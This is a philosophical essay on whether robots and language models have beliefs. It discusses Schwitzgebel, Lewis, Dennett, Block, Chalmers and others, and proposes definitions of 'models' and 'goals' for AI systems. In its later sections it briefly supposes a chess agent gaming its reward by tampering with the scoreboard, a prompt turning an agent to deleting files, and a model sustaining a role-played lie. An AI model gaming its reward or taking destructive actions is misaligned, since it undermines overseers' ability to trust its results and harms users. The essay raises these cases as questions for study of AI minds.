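Schwitzgebel calls his version of this view superficialism. A superficialist about some property holds that only fairly obvious facts about a thing determine whether it has that property. Superficialists can differ about which facts count as superficial. One superficialist about cats might say that a robot is a cat if it looks and acts enough like one, while another might require the right internal organs but not the right DNA.

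For belief, the surface consists of three kinds of disposition. If someone believes that there is beer in the fridge, their behavioural dispositions include going to the fridge when they want a beer and saying yes when a guest asks if there is any. Their cognitive dispositions include drawing conclusions, such as concluding that there is beer near Jennifer when they learn that she is in the kitchen. Their phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as picturing the bottles or feeling surprised to find only milk. Anyone who reliably has this pattern across many situations believes that there is beer in the fridge.

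The cognitive dispositions involve inference, which happens inside the believer, but Schwitzgebel defines the states involved by their connections with behaviour, experience and one another, without mentioning neurons or low-level architecture. He thinks Lewis's method of replacing names with variables could in principle remove the cognitive words altogether. Concluding that there is beer near Jennifer would then be, roughly, entering a state that makes one likely to send thirsty guests in her direction.

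Nobody could list all the dispositions that go with a belief, and each holds only if other things are equal. Someone who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous will normally avoid them, but she might wear them to repel an unwanted suitor. Schwitzgebel also counts that choice as part of the pattern of dispositions that goes with her belief.

He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert has a brain that makes her outgoing, but *being* an extravert is just being disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do. A visitor from Alpha Centauri with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, even if a different mechanism produced them. The comparison is a good answer to the charge that superficialism is unscientific, because psychologists can study extraversion without defining it by its mechanism. But it doesn't show that belief is more like extraversion than like water, and a defender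 of the human-centred view denies that it is.

Superficialism also protects the claim that humans have beliefs from discoveries about how the mind is built. Around 1990 several philosophers argued that connectionism threatened this claim. Connectionists model the mind as a network of simple connected units, without the separately stored sentences that some philosophers expected to find. Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995) defends a reading of common-sense psychology that is immune to this threat. If belief required a certain architecture, we might discover that we lack it and so have no beliefs. Superficialism avoids this risk because it takes belief to be a pattern of dispositions, which our behavior shows we have, whatever is in our heads.

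Schwitzgebel uses the example of a robot that assists a nurse to explain how people will come to say that robots "believe" things. People will find it useful to distinguish a robot that goes straight to the drawer where the pills are from one that has to search. Suppose somebody moves the pills while the robot is out. At pill time, the robot goes back to the old drawer and tells people that the pills are there. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether somebody has moved them. The easiest explanation is that it believed the pills were still in the drawer. Schwitzgebel expects this way of talking to become so natural that doubts about whether the robot *really* believes anything will seem like a philosopher's quibble.

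He applies a similar test to language models. To pass, a model should assert a proposition consistently, use it in drawing conclusions and not abandon it without new evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and arrived at cobalt. He concluded that such models probably lacked even the behavioural side of a belief about which element was there, although they were much more consistent about the capital of France. Models have become far more reliable since then, so the example illustrates the test better than it describes current systems.

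### Working out what Karl believes

Interpretationists start from how we make sense of someone. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. Lewis asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. He wants to know what *makes* it true that Karl believes one thing rather than another, so it doesn't matter that nobody will ever have so much information. Chalmers assigns this question to the second branch of psychosemantics.

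Lewis's answer is that the correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies six principles:

- **Charity:** Karl believes what he ought to believe and wants what he ought to want, allowing for the life he has had.
- **Rationalisation:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he moves.
- **Truthfulness:** He and the people he talks to try to say only what is true in their language, and expect this of one another.
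- **Generativity:** A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
- **The triangle principle:** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Suppose Karl is standing at a bus stop, and his arm goes up as a bus comes into view. Light from the bus has reached his eyes, so by charity he believes that a bus is coming. By rationalisation, he wants to catch it and believes that raising his arm will make it stop. His movement would make as much sense if he wanted the bus to go away and believed that raised arms frighten buses. Charity counts against that interpretation, because nothing in his life has given him a reason to believe that buses can be frightened this way.

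Charity doesn't require Karl to agree with us. In Lewis's more careful version, there must be a single way of forming beliefs from evidence, F, and a single set of basic values, V, such that approximately:

> F(our evidence) = our beliefs, and F(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs
>
> V(our beliefs) = our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) = Karl's desires

If someone has lied to Karl about buses all his life, he should have the false beliefs we would have had in his place.

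Donald Davidson proposed a method that relies more on language. As Lewis presents it, an interpreter starts with the sentences Karl accepts and works out their meanings and his beliefs together, choosing the interpretation that makes him right as often as possible. Lewis thinks this neglects beliefs that people show through their actions. He prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all his behaviour, and then the meanings of his words. The difference could matter for machines, since Lewis's order suits a household robot that never speaks, while a chatbot that only writes gives Davidson's interpreter more evidence.

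Two interpretations might fit equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* connects Davidson's work with W. V. Quine's view that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe. Lewis accepts some indeterminacy, for example when a compulsive thief's desires are confused and no interpretation fits well. But if someone proved that two very different interpretations of Karl fitted all the principles perfectly, Lewis would conclude that some principles were missing.

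The source of the principles matters most to the argument about chauvinism. Lewis takes them from the common-sense theory of persons and excludes "esoteric scientific findings" because, he says, they would change the subject. Law 4 of the toy theory could therefore never be one of his principles. Inner states still have a place in his account, since his 1983 postscript identifies attitudes with physical states. But scientists who discovered which physical state was Karl's belief about the bus would learn nothing about what it takes to be a belief.

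### Predicting what a believer will do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, bases his account of belief on prediction. An engineer could predict from physics when an alarm clock will ring, but most of us assume that it works as designed and look at the time on the dial. When a thing is too complicated for either method, we can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

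Dennett's strategy gives us predictions about people, animals and chess computers that we could not get in any other practical way. He uses this to answer the objection that his view counts everything as a believer. His own example is the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that we knew this already and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

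But a human being might be as simple as a lectern to someone clever enough. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything we do from the motions of particles. A human overhears Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call and learns that someone is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

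Suppose the Martian predicts each movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares in General Motors by telephone. He still misses a real pattern if he doesn't see that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that beliefs are perfectly objective, although one can detect them only by taking the intentional stance.

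### Going whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then add assumptions about how mental states depend on one another. Answering a question, one might think, requires a view about the answer and the aim of giving it. Having these attitudes requires having others, so they conclude that ChatGPT has the whole set, including beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. Cappelen and Dever say that they are not functionalists and that their argument does not presuppose functionalism.

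Cappelen and Dever also deny that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, can help us discover a model's mental states. Chalmers hopes to use those computations to compile his thought log. If Cappelen and Dever are right, talking to the model would be a better way to compile it.

Cappelen and Dever spend much of their introduction on bad arguments from the other side. Critics often say that a language model is just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that a van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* that. Other critics point to the models' mistakes. Cappelen and Dever compare these critics to imaginary aliens with perfect memories who notice that humans can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago, and infer that humans have no minds.

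These replies remove some reasons for doubt, but the positive argument still depends heavily on the first step. A sceptic will say that we observe only text, and that "it understood the question" is already an interpretation. The links between attitudes can't settle this, because they can be used to argue for either side. Cappelen and Dever start from the claim that the model answers questions and infer that it has whatever answering requires, but a sceptic can start by denying that it has some of those things and conclude that it doesn't really answer.

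### A machine that looks up its replies

The usual objection to all these views is that they are liberal in Block's sense, meaning that they grant beliefs to things that have none. DeVita makes this objection to interpretationism in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to find the dust, but he thinks this explanation is inaccurate. He adds that language models lack the neural and motivational causes that words like "believe" indirectly refer to. Interpretationists would deny that the words refer to such causes, so this argument relies on a premise they would reject. DeVita's other point, that attributing beliefs can make sense of behaviour without being accurate, is harder to dismiss.

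Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine whose conversation would be as coherent as anyone's. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After you type a third, it picks a conversation that begins with all three and prints the fourth, and so on for an hour.

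The machine can reply sensibly to anything you might type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, and he says the machine has no mental states. He credits any wit in its replies to its programmers. He compares it to a man called Jones, who seems to be a genius when he plays two grandmasters at once, but is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other.

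Typing isn't essential to the example. Block imagines Martians with eyes that work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, so only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a given time. In principle, programmers could list every sequence and store a suitable movement for each. A household robot could then bring in the washing by looking up each movement.

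Nobody could build such a machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation needs 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The same arithmetic shows that no language model can be a complete table of this kind. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence *is*. Superficialists can't easily object to this, because their own best examples are imaginary aliens such as Rudolfo, and a definition of belief that has to be correct for him also has to be correct for the table.

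### Ruling out the table

Some defenders of the intentional stance might accept that the machine has beliefs, at least for an hour, but Dennett did not. In a reply to an early version of Block's paper, he proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion of search. In such an explosion, each extra step multiplies the resources needed, for example by ten, so that two extra steps take a hundred times as much. The machine's table grows in this way with each additional sentence.

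Block has three answers. He says Dennett has given up the original view, because the new condition concerns how a system produces its replies. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If it means *postponing* the explosion for long enough, some cleverly compressed table might meet it. If it means *avoiding* the explosion altogether, humans might not meet it, since our methods may work only because the problems we face are short. Finally, he thinks someone can always devise another counterexample. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and makes a robot do whatever you would do. The computer might need no explosive search, but Block suggests it is calculating those paths and not thinking your thoughts. He admits that his argument for this is incomplete.

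Block is right that Dennett's condition is a concession, but it is a small one. The condition doesn't require thinking the way humans do, so the calm Martian can meet it as easily as we can. Someone who adopts it must accept that inner workings matter to belief, but can still hold that the specifically human details are irrelevant.

Dennett's *True Believers* suggests another response. We could call one of a thermostat's states the belief that the room is too cold, but if we connected the thermostat to a water tank, the same state would be about the water level. If we give the thermostat eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it can be put to fewer other uses, until we can hardly interpret its states as being about anything but heat and that room. Dennett infers that his apparently shallow test severely constrains what a believer can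 be like inside. That is plausible for any machine we could build, but the test doesn't exclude Block's table, which passes by having an impossibly large memory.

The toy theory offers a better way to exclude the table machine. By law 2, beliefs about the rain and the washing combine to cause a further belief, so they must be distinct states. The machine's only state is its place in the conversation so far. That one state produces everything the machine says about both the rain and the washing, so it lacks the separate states that law 2 requires. An analytic functionalist can therefore deny that the machine has beliefs without relying on any law discovered in the laboratory, and still accept that the Martian has them.

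This reply has a drawback too. If beliefs have to be distinct causes, scientists could in principle discover that human brains contain no such states, which brings back the threat from connectionism. Block considers the similar possibility that humans turn out to work like his machine. He thinks the evidence is overwhelmingly against this, but he isn't sure what he would say about human intelligence if it were true.

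The table might have many of a believer's behavioural dispositions, but on Schwitzgebel's view it is at best an in-between case if it has no experiences. He therefore has less need for a condition on processing.

### Whose pattern, and whose standards?

None of these views makes belief depend on undiscovered facts about human cognition. Belief can still depend on humans in another way, because the pattern a believer has to fit, or the standard an interpreter applies, may come from humans.

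This troubles Dennett least. The calm Martian is easy to predict from the intentional stance, so on his view she has beliefs. He had written in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on who is trying to predict it and how, which might suggest that she has beliefs only from a human point of view. By 1981 he was discouraging that reading. He held that we are free to take the stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. He also held that the stance is not peculiar to humans, since any creatures that theorise and communicate have to take it towards themselves.

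Human interests may still help decide which patterns are worth naming. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett describes his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It has the same metaphysical status as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. A Martian might find our concept of belief about as useful as we find the lost sock centre, but she could still have beliefs.

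Lewis's principle of charity explicitly refers to us: Karl ought to believe what *we* think he ought to believe. Lewis anticipates the objection that this is only our opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" The calm Martian easily satisfies the principle, because she learns from evidence much as we do. A second Martian, who took every wet day as a sign of drought, would fit the principle badly and might have no definite beliefs. But it isn't obvious that this second Martian does have beliefs about the weather, so excluding her isn't obviously chauvinist.

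On Schwitzgebel's view, the calm Martian believes that it is raining as long as she is conscious and has roughly the right experiences, since being untroubled by her mistakes is only one departure from the usual pattern. But Schwitzgebel also considers a creature that avoids plaid dungarees and whose only experience on seeing them is the sound of a trumpet. He expects people to be much less willing to say that this creature believes the dungarees are hideous. So a Martian who acts sensibly, but whose experiences are nothing like ours, might not be a clear case of a believer. The list of experiences that go with belief, such as surprise and inner speech, comes from humans, and we don't know how much of it an alien would share.

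Unlike this Martian, a robot without experiences can't be a full believer, however well it looks after the pills. Whether that is chauvinist depends on whether experience is part of belief. Requiring experience doesn't favour humans as such, because Martians and perhaps some future machines could be conscious too.

Stephen Stich's 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* argues that the comparison with ourselves is part of what belief ascriptions mean. Roughly, to say that someone believes it is raining is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would normally cause us to say sincerely that it is raining. States can be similar in how they interact with other states, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what they are about. Which similarities matter depends partly on the purpose of the conversation. The Martian's state is similar enough to the farmer's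 if he cares only about whether she will bring in the washing, but a psychologist who studies how people cope with being wrong could reasonably say that the two states are not similar enough.

On Stich's account, then, whether the Martian has beliefs depends on which similarities interest the ascriber, and these can include similarities in inner workings. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011), Stich describes ordinary talk about beliefs as projective, context sensitive and observer relative, and says that scientists should not welcome it in serious work. If he is right, whether a robot really believes something depends on who is asking and why.

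Curry (2018), in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, also ties belief to those who ascribe it. He holds that someone has an attitude of belief if her ways of acting, thinking and feeling form a kind of pattern that some real attributor (a person or creature who ascribes beliefs) equates with taking things to be a certain way. He distinguishes this attitude from the states that cognitive scientists call beliefs. He compares his view to the idea that colours depend on a relation between objects and perceivers. A petal that looks plain yellow to us may have markings that a bee can see, and neither we nor the bee need be mistaken about its colour.

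On this view, the Martian believes that it is raining, relative to any attributor who identifies her way of living with taking it to be raining. The attributor doesn't have to be human, so Martians who ascribe beliefs to one another can have beliefs even if no human ascribes any to them. The same goes for a robot, but two attributors who identify different patterns could disagree about its beliefs without either being wrong. Chalmers worried about AI systems that seem to have beliefs but do not, and on Curry's account we would first have to say to whom they seem to have them.

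## Generalised propositional attitudes, defined to cover humans and machines alike

Chalmers's second reply to the chauvinism objection is that even if "belief" turned out to name something only humans have, we could define a state that humans and machines share, and use it to explain what machines do. He calls such states generalised propositional attitudes. An engineer who wants to know why a nursing robot keeps going back to an empty drawer could explain it with such a state, so she may not need to wait for philosophers to agree about belief.

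Defining generalised propositional attitudes is a form of conceptual engineering, the design and repair of concepts. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, Chalmers distinguishes designing a new concept from fixing an old one, and using a new word from reusing an old one. Most of the new words for generalised attitudes already exist. AI researchers talk about a system's models, goals and probabilities where they would talk about a person's beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence.

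The theorist chooses the definition, so no undiscovered fact about humans can be part of it. Law 4 can disqualify the calm Martian only if somebody writes it into the definition. Keeping such facts out is easy, but it is harder to define attitudes that still serve the purposes for which people wanted beliefs and desires.

### What Chalmers generalises

Chalmers generalises the attitude, its object and the kind of thing that can have it. He grants that the everyday attitude terms "belief" and "desire" are crude and vague, and thinks researchers may replace them with more precise categories as they learn how AI systems work.

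The object of an attitude need not be a proposition in the traditional sense either. On one standard view, a proposition consists of concepts, roughly as a sentence consists of words. A mouse's map of its surroundings may have no such structure, but it can still be right or wrong. It is wrong if it puts the food to the left of the nest when the food is to the right. Chalmers suggests describing what the map represents as a spatial structure, or as a set of possible worlds (all those in which the map is accurate). The mouse then has a generalised attitude to that structure. The Martian who thinks entirely in maps has generalised attitudes too, although an account that requires sentence-like representations would exclude this Martian.

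Finally, Chalmers's generalised attitudes don't require a mind. People usually take beliefs to be mental states, so anyone who thinks that AI systems have no minds, perhaps because they lack consciousness or understanding, will deny that they have beliefs. Fewer people object to saying that a machine has a model or a goal. Chalmers's simplest example is a thermostat set to 70 degrees in a room at 60. He doubts that it has attitudes in the ordinary sense, but thinks it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 and aims at 70. He leaves open exactly what conditions such states must meet and how much they explain.

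### Belief* and quasi-belief

Schwitzgebel's belief* is a more specific concept of this sort. It requires the behavioural side of belief, plus any inner states that we can define by their connections with behaviour, and leaves out conscious experience. To believe* a proposition, a language model should assert it steadily and rarely deny it, claim not to know it, or deny what plainly follows from it. In early 2025 Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles were better than eggs. It gave different answers at different times, so he concluded that it probably had no belief* about the matter. He deliberately keeps the conditions vague because he thinks an ascription only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand.

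Chalmers's own version, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, is the quasi-belief. Congdon (2025) quotes the definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Roughly, a system quasi-believes something if it would count as believing it under an appropriate scheme for interpreting behaviour. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers only uses it to define a new term, so he doesn't have to defend interpretationism, which he says is very controversial.

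A quasi-belief can also be a real belief. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France normally quasi-believes it too, and if interpretationism is true, every quasi-belief is a belief. Saying that a language model quasi-believes something therefore leaves open whether the model believes it. The claim that the model *only* quasi-believes it would need a further argument.

Block's lookup machine shows how quasi-beliefs differ from the attitudes that Chalmers wants in a thought log. For an hour the machine's replies make as much sense as Aunt Bertha's, so it presumably has quasi-beliefs like hers. Block concludes that the machine has no thoughts, but quasi-beliefs don't require any. Chalmers, however, wants to read the entries in a thought log off a system's inner workings, and the machine has no separate states for the rain and the washing. A definition of generalised attitudes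 can therefore set requirements for a system's inner workings without requiring them to be human.

### A pair of attitudes made from information and use

The two usual ingredients of content, information and use, are enough to build a simple pair:

> A state of a system **models** p if it tends to occur when p is true, in the conditions of the system's evolution, training or design, and tends to make the system act in ways that would serve its goals if p were true. A state of a system is a **goal** that q if it tends to make the system choose actions that it models as bringing q about.

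Because the definition refers to training and design, it allows a state to be mistaken. If somebody moves the pills, the robot's state no longer matches where they are, but it is still the type of state that occurred when pills were in that drawer during the robot's training. The two definitions refer to each other, as those of belief and desire do, but Lewis's method of defining both terms at once avoids circularity.

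Researchers have found states in real networks that are close to being models in this sense. Chalmers describes work from 2023 in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell from the network's activity whether a given square held a black tile. The probe succeeded, which is evidence that the network carries information about the tile. When researchers changed the activity from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that better suited a white tile, which is evidence that it uses this information.

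The man who sees the rain has a brain state that tends to occur when it is raining and sends him out for the washing, which serves his goal of keeping it dry. He also believes that it is raining, but he would meet the definition even if this state were not a belief. The calm Martian also meets it. The pair also explains how the Martian could disagree with the farmer about tomorrow's weather even if, as Shea's view suggests, only the farmer has a belief. He models that it will rain and she models that it won't, so one of them is wrong.

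The chess agent gives its queen move an 0.8 chance of winning, so the definition has to allow for degrees. Suppose that a win is worth 1 to the agent, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and that the move will lose if it doesn't win. The move is then worth

> 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

An agent that rates its move at 0.8 should decline a draw, which is worth 0.5, but it should accept if it rates the move at only 0.4. An agent whose choices change in this way is using the number as a probability. The number carries the right information if, over many games, moves the agent rates at 0.8 win about 80% of the time. A future win can't cause the agent's present state, but the two can be correlated because both depend on the position on the board.

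Surprisingly, the thermostat does not qualify. It has a state that correlates with a room temperature of 60 degrees and switches on the heating. But the thermostat doesn't model the heating as something that will warm the room; only its designer knew that it would. So it has no goal, and therefore can't meet the use condition for having a model either.

To include the thermostat, we can loosen the definition of a goal. Let a state be a goal that q if it tends to make the system act in ways that would bring q about if its models were true. This is close to a principle that Chalmers gives for desire. The four cases then look like this:

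| System | What it models | Its goal | Does it meet the stricter definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with washing | It is raining | The washing stays dry | Yes |
| Calm Martian | It is raining | The washing stays dry | Yes |
| Chess agent | This queen move will win (0.8) | It wins the game | Yes |
| Thermostat | The room is at 60 degrees | The room is at 70 degrees | No |

Neither version covers everything that humans believe. The number 7 is always prime, so every state a person could be in occurs when 7 is prime, and the information condition excludes nothing. Chalmers favours giving information the main role in perception and inference the main role in thought, which would bring back something like law 2 for abstract subjects. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) also proposes conditions that a representation inside a language model should meet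 before researchers treat it as belief-like.

### Changing the subject

Learning that an AI system models things does not tell us whether it *believes* them. Similarly, if a customer asks a jeweller whether a stone is a diamond, and he replies that it is certainly a "sparkler", a word he has just invented for anything that sparkles, he has not answered her question.

Chalmers can accept this. He offers the second reply in case his view of the word "belief" is wrong, so the reply isn't meant to show that AI systems have beliefs. Whether it matters that the subject has changed depends on why someone asked. A customer who wants a stone for a stage costume only needs to know whether it sparkles, and the engineer with the nursing robot only needs to know what the robot will do next.

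When someone proposes a new meaning for an old word, philosophers often judge the proposal partly by whether it keeps to the word's topic. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, defend a context-sensitive account of what keeping to the topic involves. This test doesn't apply to generalised attitudes as long as they keep their own names, but it will apply to Schwitzgebel's belief* if, as he predicts, people stop pronouncing the asterisk.

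New terms don't necessarily prevent disputes, either. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a dialogue on a statistics blog, a speaker tries to avoid an argument about beliefs by using the term "probability distribution", then "belief-like representation", then "risk representations". Someone in the audience objects to each term, and the objection to the last is that models don't feel things.

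The more serious danger is that people will give a word a narrow definition and then draw conclusions that depend on its richer, ordinary meaning. For example, an engineer shows that a system has a goal, a journalist reports that it wants something, and a reader concludes that it will be unhappy if it doesn't get it. The engineer's definition supports only the claim that the system has a goal.

One could instead keep the word "belief" but use it in an undemanding sense. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on arguments against attributing minds to language models, favours ascribing beliefs to them in this sense but is more cautious about consciousness. If the ordinary word already has this sense, that supports Chalmers's first reply and makes the second unnecessary.

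### Thermostats, vacuum cleaners and ELIZA

Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", in that even simple systems can have them. A Roomba robot vacuum has a map and covers the floor, so we can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cross it. Congdon thinks this dilutes the notion too much. By the same standard, he says, ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about the person it is talking to. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that looked for key words in what people typed and turned their sentences into questions. Congdon feels that talking to a modern language model is different in kind from talking to ELIZA.

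Block's charge of liberalism doesn't apply here, because by stipulation a generalised attitude need not be a mental state. Attributing quasi-beliefs to a Roomba is harmless in the same way as saying that a pebble and a planet both have mass. But the comparison works only if the notion of a generalised attitude can also be used to distinguish between the things it covers, as mass can.

The pair of attitudes defined by information and use can do some of this. Suppose someone types "My mother is ill" and ELIZA replies, "Tell me more about your family." ELIZA has a state that corresponds to the word "mother" and leads to a question about family. But it would have asked the same question if the mother had been well, so its behaviour doesn't depend on her being ill. At most, it models that someone typed "mother". ELIZA doesn't model what its questions will achieve, so on the stricter definition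 it doesn't have the goal of learning more. On the looser definition, it might have the goal of keeping the person typing.

Unlike ELIZA, a language model can ask how long the mother has been ill and change its advice when told that the illness began yesterday. Congdon may still be right that the difference isn't merely one of degree, but the engineer can describe much of it without first deciding whether either program has a mind.

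Congdon also objects that quasi-beliefs are unstable. If he tells a language model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", and he thinks that anything one prompt can reverse is a prediction about a particular context and not a psychological state. Some of these reversals are only changes in the model's output. Suppose the model plays a villain who has hidden the antidote in the attic and tells everyone it is in the cellar. To keep up the lie through a long conversation, the model has to keep track of the antidote's real location. But if a prompt makes a model that works as an agent start deleting files, its goal really has changed. We can still call it a goal while it lasts, though it doesn't much help us predict the model's behaviour if we don't know what prompts the model will receive next.

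Chalmers answers the general worry about unreliability by saying that humans are unreliable too. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, that suggests it has a false belief. If its answer depends on how the question is worded, he suggests that it makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. In the paper on quasi-beliefs, he adds that interpretation needs only a core of consistency, which he thinks current models have.

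Congdon prefers to say that AI systems "predict" and "steer" rather than believe and desire. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a system that predicts one thing and steers towards another has a pair of generalised attitudes under different names.

### Human categories and human sentences

Tsvetkov calls the project of interpreting AI systems by their attitudes attractive because it is "a human-centered approach", one we already use to explain each other. This raises the suspicion that the choice of roles still relies on the human case. Chalmers removed the details of human psychology but kept the division between states that track the world and states directed at changing it.

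Some systems may not divide up like that. Suppose that an agent learns from rewards and stores one number for each action, its estimate of the average reward that will follow. It rates one action at 0.4. The action might have a 40% chance of earning a reward of 1, or an 80% chance of earning a reward of 0.5, because

> 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

If the agent stores only the 0.4, it has no separate states for the reward's probability and size. An interpreter who expects both has to make them up.

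*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method that would be hard to apply to this agent. Researchers compare an inner state with the common-sense roles of belief, desire and intention, and classify the state if it fits exactly one of them. The agent's 0.4 seems to have part of the role of a belief and part of the role of a desire. The paper gives other reasons to doubt that researchers can apply the method successfully even in standard cases.

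Chalmers is willing to add new attitudes to the list, so he could add one for the 0.4. This answers the charge of chauvinism, since a system can have generalised attitudes of some sort without having separate models and goals. The familiar categories may still not be useful for every system. Chalmers concedes that AI psychology may be quite unlike ours, but he thinks it is hard to explain either humans or AI systems without something like goals and models.

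The sentences used to state what an attitude is about raise a similar problem. Lewis proposed a format for recording Karl's attitudes, with a blank for a sentence in our language or his. Chalmers points out that a system might have attitudes to propositions that neither language can express. He suggests inventing new notation, and accepts that it may capture them imperfectly. Even the thermostat's entry is too specific, because we write that the room is at 60 degrees although the thermostat can't distinguish a room from a cupboard. Our choice of words affects how accurately we describe the thermostat's state, but it doesn't make the state itself depend on us.

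### One log or many

A thought log would be less valuable if many different logs fitted the same system equally well. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), an abstract for a talk at the same Utrecht conference as Porot's, makes this objection, drawing on Quine and Davidson. If several incompatible sets of attitudes make equally good sense of an AI agent, the contents of its log depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that Chalmers's project must either give up interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

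A small example shows how two interpretations can tie. A robot must open one of two boxes, only one of which contains a battery. It opens the left one. Perhaps it is 80% confident that the battery is on the left, and values a battery at 10 wherever it finds it. Or perhaps it has no idea where the battery is, but values one found on the left at 16 and one found on the right at 4. The two options are then worth the same on both interpretations:

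> Left: 0.8 × 10 = 0.5 × 16 = 8
>
> Right: 0.2 × 10 = 0.5 × 4 = 2

Experiments with larger batteries won't help us choose between the two interpretations. If the battery on the right is twice as large, the robot values finding it twice as much, and the lower total rises to 4 on both interpretations.

The information condition can decide between these interpretations. Researchers can look inside the robot for a state that coincided with a battery on the left about 80% of the time during training. If such a state exists and guides the choice of box, that is a good reason to prefer the first interpretation. Quasi-beliefs lack this advantage because their definition mentions only behaviour, though the "appropriate interpretation scheme" might exclude strange preferences about the left-hand side.

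Examining an agent's internal states doesn't always settle which goal it has. During the chess agent's training, winning a game and having the program record a win may always have happened together. If so, its internal states carry information about both, and its moves serve both. To find out which is the goal, researchers would need a situation in which the agent could get the program to record a win without winning. Even then, the test might give the agent a definite goal that it didn't have before.

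Language models that only converse are even harder to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable first guesses about what animals want, but that it is much less certain what language models want, if anything. Conversation also blurs the distinction between action and utterance. When a person says one thing and does another, we usually trust the action, but when a model in a chat says two incompatible things, it isn't obvious which of them shows what it believes. Models that run programs and edit files give an interpreter more evidence.

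Besides combining use with information, Chalmers offers a partial answer. He points out that we can know nearly everything about the algorithm an AI system runs and can find out what it would do in different conditions, which nobody could do for Lewis's Karl.

Chalmers doesn't expect a log to contain every attitude. Anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete log could be infinite, and he suggests listing only active judgements or the most important attitudes. A log might also need facts about the system's surroundings. If content depends on the environment, as Putnam's example of water suggests, two identical robots on different planets could have different attitudes. In that case he would accept a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

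Some interpretations may still be tied. A log could then record only what the best interpretations have in common, which was one of Lewis's options for Karl. That is enough for the engineer when the interpretations agree about what the robot will do, but not when they disagree about something she needs to know, such as whether the chess agent would tamper with the scoreboard.

### What generalised attitudes can be used for

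Congdon thinks philosophers must eventually determine whether a language model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. How much the answer matters depends on what people want to use the attitude for.

Prediction depends least on whether we call a machine's states beliefs. If the chess agent aims at winning and models the queen move as its best chance, we can expect it to move the queen. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), discuss cases in which a language model makes up a new name, for instance for part of a diagram. They find it easier to explain what the model writes, and how it would answer further questions about the name, by attributing an intention to it than by describing its implementation in detail. Attributing a goal instead would give an equally short explanation. Such an explanation does require the model's behaviour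 to be fairly stable, and Goldstein and Levinstein say that the data on language models is "not decisive".

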